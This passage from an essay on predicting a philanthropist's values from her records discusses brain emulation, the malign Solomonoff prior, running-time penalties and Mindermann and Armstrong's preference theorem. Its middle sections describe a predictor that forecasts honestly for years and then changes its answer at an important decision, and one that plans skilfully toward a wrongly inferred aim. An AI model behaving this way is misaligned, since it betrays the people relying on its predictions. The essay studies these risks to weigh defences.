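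A program of this kind would be useless to the trustees because it would reproduce the founder's words by replaying history, and in that history she dies twenty years before the laboratory's request arrives. To ask her about the request, they would have to find her in the simulation and change what she read. They could instead insist on a program that accepts new inputs, but they could not tell from the record whether it handled them correctly, because any response to an input that never occurred fits the record equally well.

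In *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, an early exchange on LessWrong, one participant expects the most probable program that generates a long string of a person's data to be "functionally similar to an upload", meaning an emulation. He admits that someone would still have to separate the person from the rest of the world. He expects clever tricks to solve this, but does not describe any.

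### Programs with people in them

Christiano's 2011 post also considers an agent with far greater resources that simulates the person and the experiment she is in. Such an agent could control the results without her noticing. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops this into an argument that a program chosen because it is short could be dangerous.

The argument begins with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules and can produce complicated patterns. The essay's guess, by analogy, is that 10 to 1,000 bytes might be enough to specify a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might work out that people elsewhere use short programs to make predictions, and that their own universe is one of those programs. They could then simulate our universe and make their program's output match what the person said. The program would predict her perfectly for years.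 When someone used it for an important decision, such as what a powerful AI should value, the beings could change its answer to suit themselves.

According to the essay, a program that predicts honestly and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts honestly, because the cheating follows from the beings' own plans and nobody has to write it into the program. Beings in different universes also need not cancel out by pushing in different directions. On the essay's account, a single universe could have most of the influence, since every extra bit halves a program's weight.

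These replies keep the argument viable, but they don't show that such beings would control the prediction. Their influence depends on how long their program is compared with the shortest honest one. If it is 100 bits longer, its starting weight is about 10³⁰ times smaller and the beings have almost no influence, whereas they have nearly all of it if their program is 100 bits shorter. Nobody can calculate either length, and the essay's figures are guesses.

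A limit on running time offers better protection. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* discusses an AI that gives slow programs less weight, so it needs evidence before relying on them. It would begin with rough models of people and, according to the post, would likely far surpass human performance long before it could simulate anyone perfectly. People already manage with very rough models of each other.

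How much a penalty on running time helps depends on its size. A common version adds one bit to a program's effective length each time its running time doubles. The penalty for a simulation of 10¹⁰⁰ steps would then be only about 332 bits, which a large enough body of data could outweigh. A fixed limit that allows only programs the builders could run is safer, because no real computer could simulate a universe.

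### Predicting a plan by planning

A fixed limit may also exclude a brain emulation. In *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a critic of Christiano's approach suggests that an AI told to follow its simulated makers' advice might report that it needed a computer a billion times more powerful. The reply is that an approximate answer would be enough, since people can guess what they will think tomorrow without simulating their own brains.

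The approximation might come from the predictor's own ability to plan. To predict how the founder would have organized a new hospital, a predictor could infer her aims and work out a good way to achieve them. This takes far less computing than simulating her neurons, but it adds a new risk, because a predictor may be better at planning than at identifying aims. Suppose the founder paid for children's wards because she cared about children, but the predictor infers that she wanted public gratitude. Either aim might have led her to fund the same wards for forty years. If the trustees then asked the predictor how to spend the rest of her money over the next century, it might give them a skillful plan for winning gratitude.

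More data would correct a predictor's mistaken aim if the data included cases where the right aim led to a different choice, because a similar model with the right aim would then predict better. Builders also don't need a complete theory of planning to train the predictor, just as they can train a network to forecast the weather without giving it a theory of weather. But to predict a year of the founder's reflection, the predictor would have to keep choosing which thoughts to pursue, and her papers may contain few examples of her doing this. A nearly perfect predictor would be safe to consult, but one that plans well and is right about her aims only most of the time would be dangerous.

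### Counting the bits

Suppose the founder spoke 16,000 words a day, a fairly typical amount, for 60 years, and someone wrote down every word:

16,000 × 365 × 60 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁸ words

At about 10 bits of information a word, the transcript would contain 3.5 × 10⁹ bits, or roughly 440 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. If it takes four bits to specify the strength of each, specifying them all takes 4 × 10¹⁴ bits. That is more than 100,000 times as much information as the transcript contains, and the founder would have had to talk for about seven million years to produce it.

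A lifetime of speech would leave nearly all of the information about her synapses undetermined, because *n* bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Other behavior and brain recordings would add some information, but the benefactor's hundred hours of scans would provide only about 240 million numbers.

Preferring short programs makes the search even less likely to produce an emulation. A program that stores the transcript of the founder's speech and prints it would be hardly longer than the transcript. The shortest program that fits her speech can't be longer than that, so it can't be an emulation that lists her synapses one by one, because that list would be longer than the transcript. The stored transcript couldn't answer a new question. A shorter and more useful program would find patterns in what she said, and those patterns need not correspond to synapses.

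The count doesn't rule out a more compact emulation, because the 10¹⁴ synapses may not all need to be specified separately. The human genome guides the growth of the whole brain with about 6 × 10⁹ bits, nearly all of them the same in everyone. In principle, a program could simulate the growth of the founder's brain from her genes and everything she sensed, but nobody recorded everything she sensed, and chance also affects how a brain develops.

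Because people are similar, builders would also need less data from the founder herself. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the neocortex, which handles most complex thought, as having a relatively simple and consistent structure. Builders could learn about shared structure from other people and use the founder's data only for what was particular to her. But according to the same article, much of what the neocortex does is learned, and the founder's moral views would be among the things she learned.

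A record of her judgment may not have to describe her synapses. If her judgment depended on ten million yes-or-no features, as in an earlier example, a predictor would have to determine only 10⁷ bits, and the transcript contains 350 times as many. Christiano makes the related point in *What is paul-boxing?* that how a brain is physically represented makes little difference to predictions of a person.

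The number of bits doesn't measure their relevance, and most conversation is about things like dinner and the weather. If only one bit in a thousand of the founder's speech reflected her moral judgment, 3.5 million useful bits would remain, about a third of what the predictor needed. Many of those would be redundant, because her five hundredth refusal to fund a painful experiment would add little to the first ten. More data on questions the predictor still gets wrong can bring it closer to the founder's judgment function without bringing it noticeably closer to reproducing her synapses.

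### Answers without values

Even a predictor that had the founder's judgment function exactly right would leave open which of her answers expressed her values and which were mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behavior as the product of two things. A reward function, *R*, represents how much she values each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, turns those values into behavior, and includes all her biases and errors. Her policy, π, is what she actually does in every situation:

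*p*(*R*) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that an observer already knows an agent's whole policy, so watching the agent for longer would reveal nothing new. It then proves that any reward function is compatible with that policy. For example, whatever values we attribute to the founder, some planner could produce her behavior from them.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Suppose the founder protected animals all her life. The obvious reading is that she cared about them and usually acted sensibly on that concern. The opposite reading is that she wanted animals to suffer and reliably did the reverse of what she wanted. To see that this fits equally well, let −*p* be a planner that treats every value as its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then:

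(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

The second reading needs only two extra minus signs, so the two are almost equally short in any reasonable programming language. More evidence about her behavior cannot help us choose between them, and neither can her own testimony. If she told us that she loved animals, under the second reading this would be another case of her doing the reverse of what she wanted.

Some of the shortest explanations of the founder's behavior are absurd. One is that she valued nothing and simply behaved as she did. Another is that she only ever wanted to do exactly what she was doing, which makes her perfectly rational. Each takes only slightly more bits than the shortest description of her behavior. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because it has to contain enough information to generate the behavior.

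Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than these. It would have to specify the size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and their opinions can change with the order of the questions. These are reasons to expect a long explanation, but not a proof. If the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation may be among the shortest, but then its opposite will be too.

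The result matters little to trustees who only want the founder's answer, but a great deal to anyone who wants to correct her mistakes or have an AI pursue her aims more skillfully than she could. A predictor can reproduce the effect of wording on philosophers' choices, but to decide which of two conflicting choices is the mistake, we need a claim about what people value or what counts as rational. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a normative assumption, and we cannot get it from observation alone.

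Christiano's approach needs fewer such assumptions. In *What is paul-boxing?* he advises against specifying values by defining a human mind. Given even a rough description of people, he would instead give an AI an indirect instruction, such as to do what people want and ask them when the time comes. When the AI can't ask, it would predict what they would say after thinking in a favorable environment. He also says that putting a person in a box was never really necessary. Under this approach, the AI has to predict the founder's answers but doesn't have to separate her values from her errors. The approach still assumes that her answers after reflection express what she wants, and somebody has to decide which environments are favorable.

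*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* criticizes this for leaving all the hard work to simulated people. It favors having researchers discover how human beings make decisions and then idealize that process by its own standards. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the theorem concerns behavior and the researchers would study the brain as well. They would still need to assume which parts of the process set the standards and which parts fall short of them.

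That assumption might be quite short. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a program that inspects the algorithm producing someone's behavior. It looks for one component that assigns values and another that uses the first to choose actions. If it finds both and can confirm that the algorithm works this way, it reports the values. No inspector can succeed with every algorithm, since programmers can disguise what their code does, but a simple one could succeed with many algorithms far more complicated than itself.

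An emulation would be better than even a perfect predictor for finding the founder's values by inspecting internal components. Two predictors could both give all the founder's answers but have different components, so an inspector might report different values for each. A faithful emulation's components would correspond to parts of the founder's brain, although nobody knows whether a brain keeps what a person wants separate from how she pursues it.
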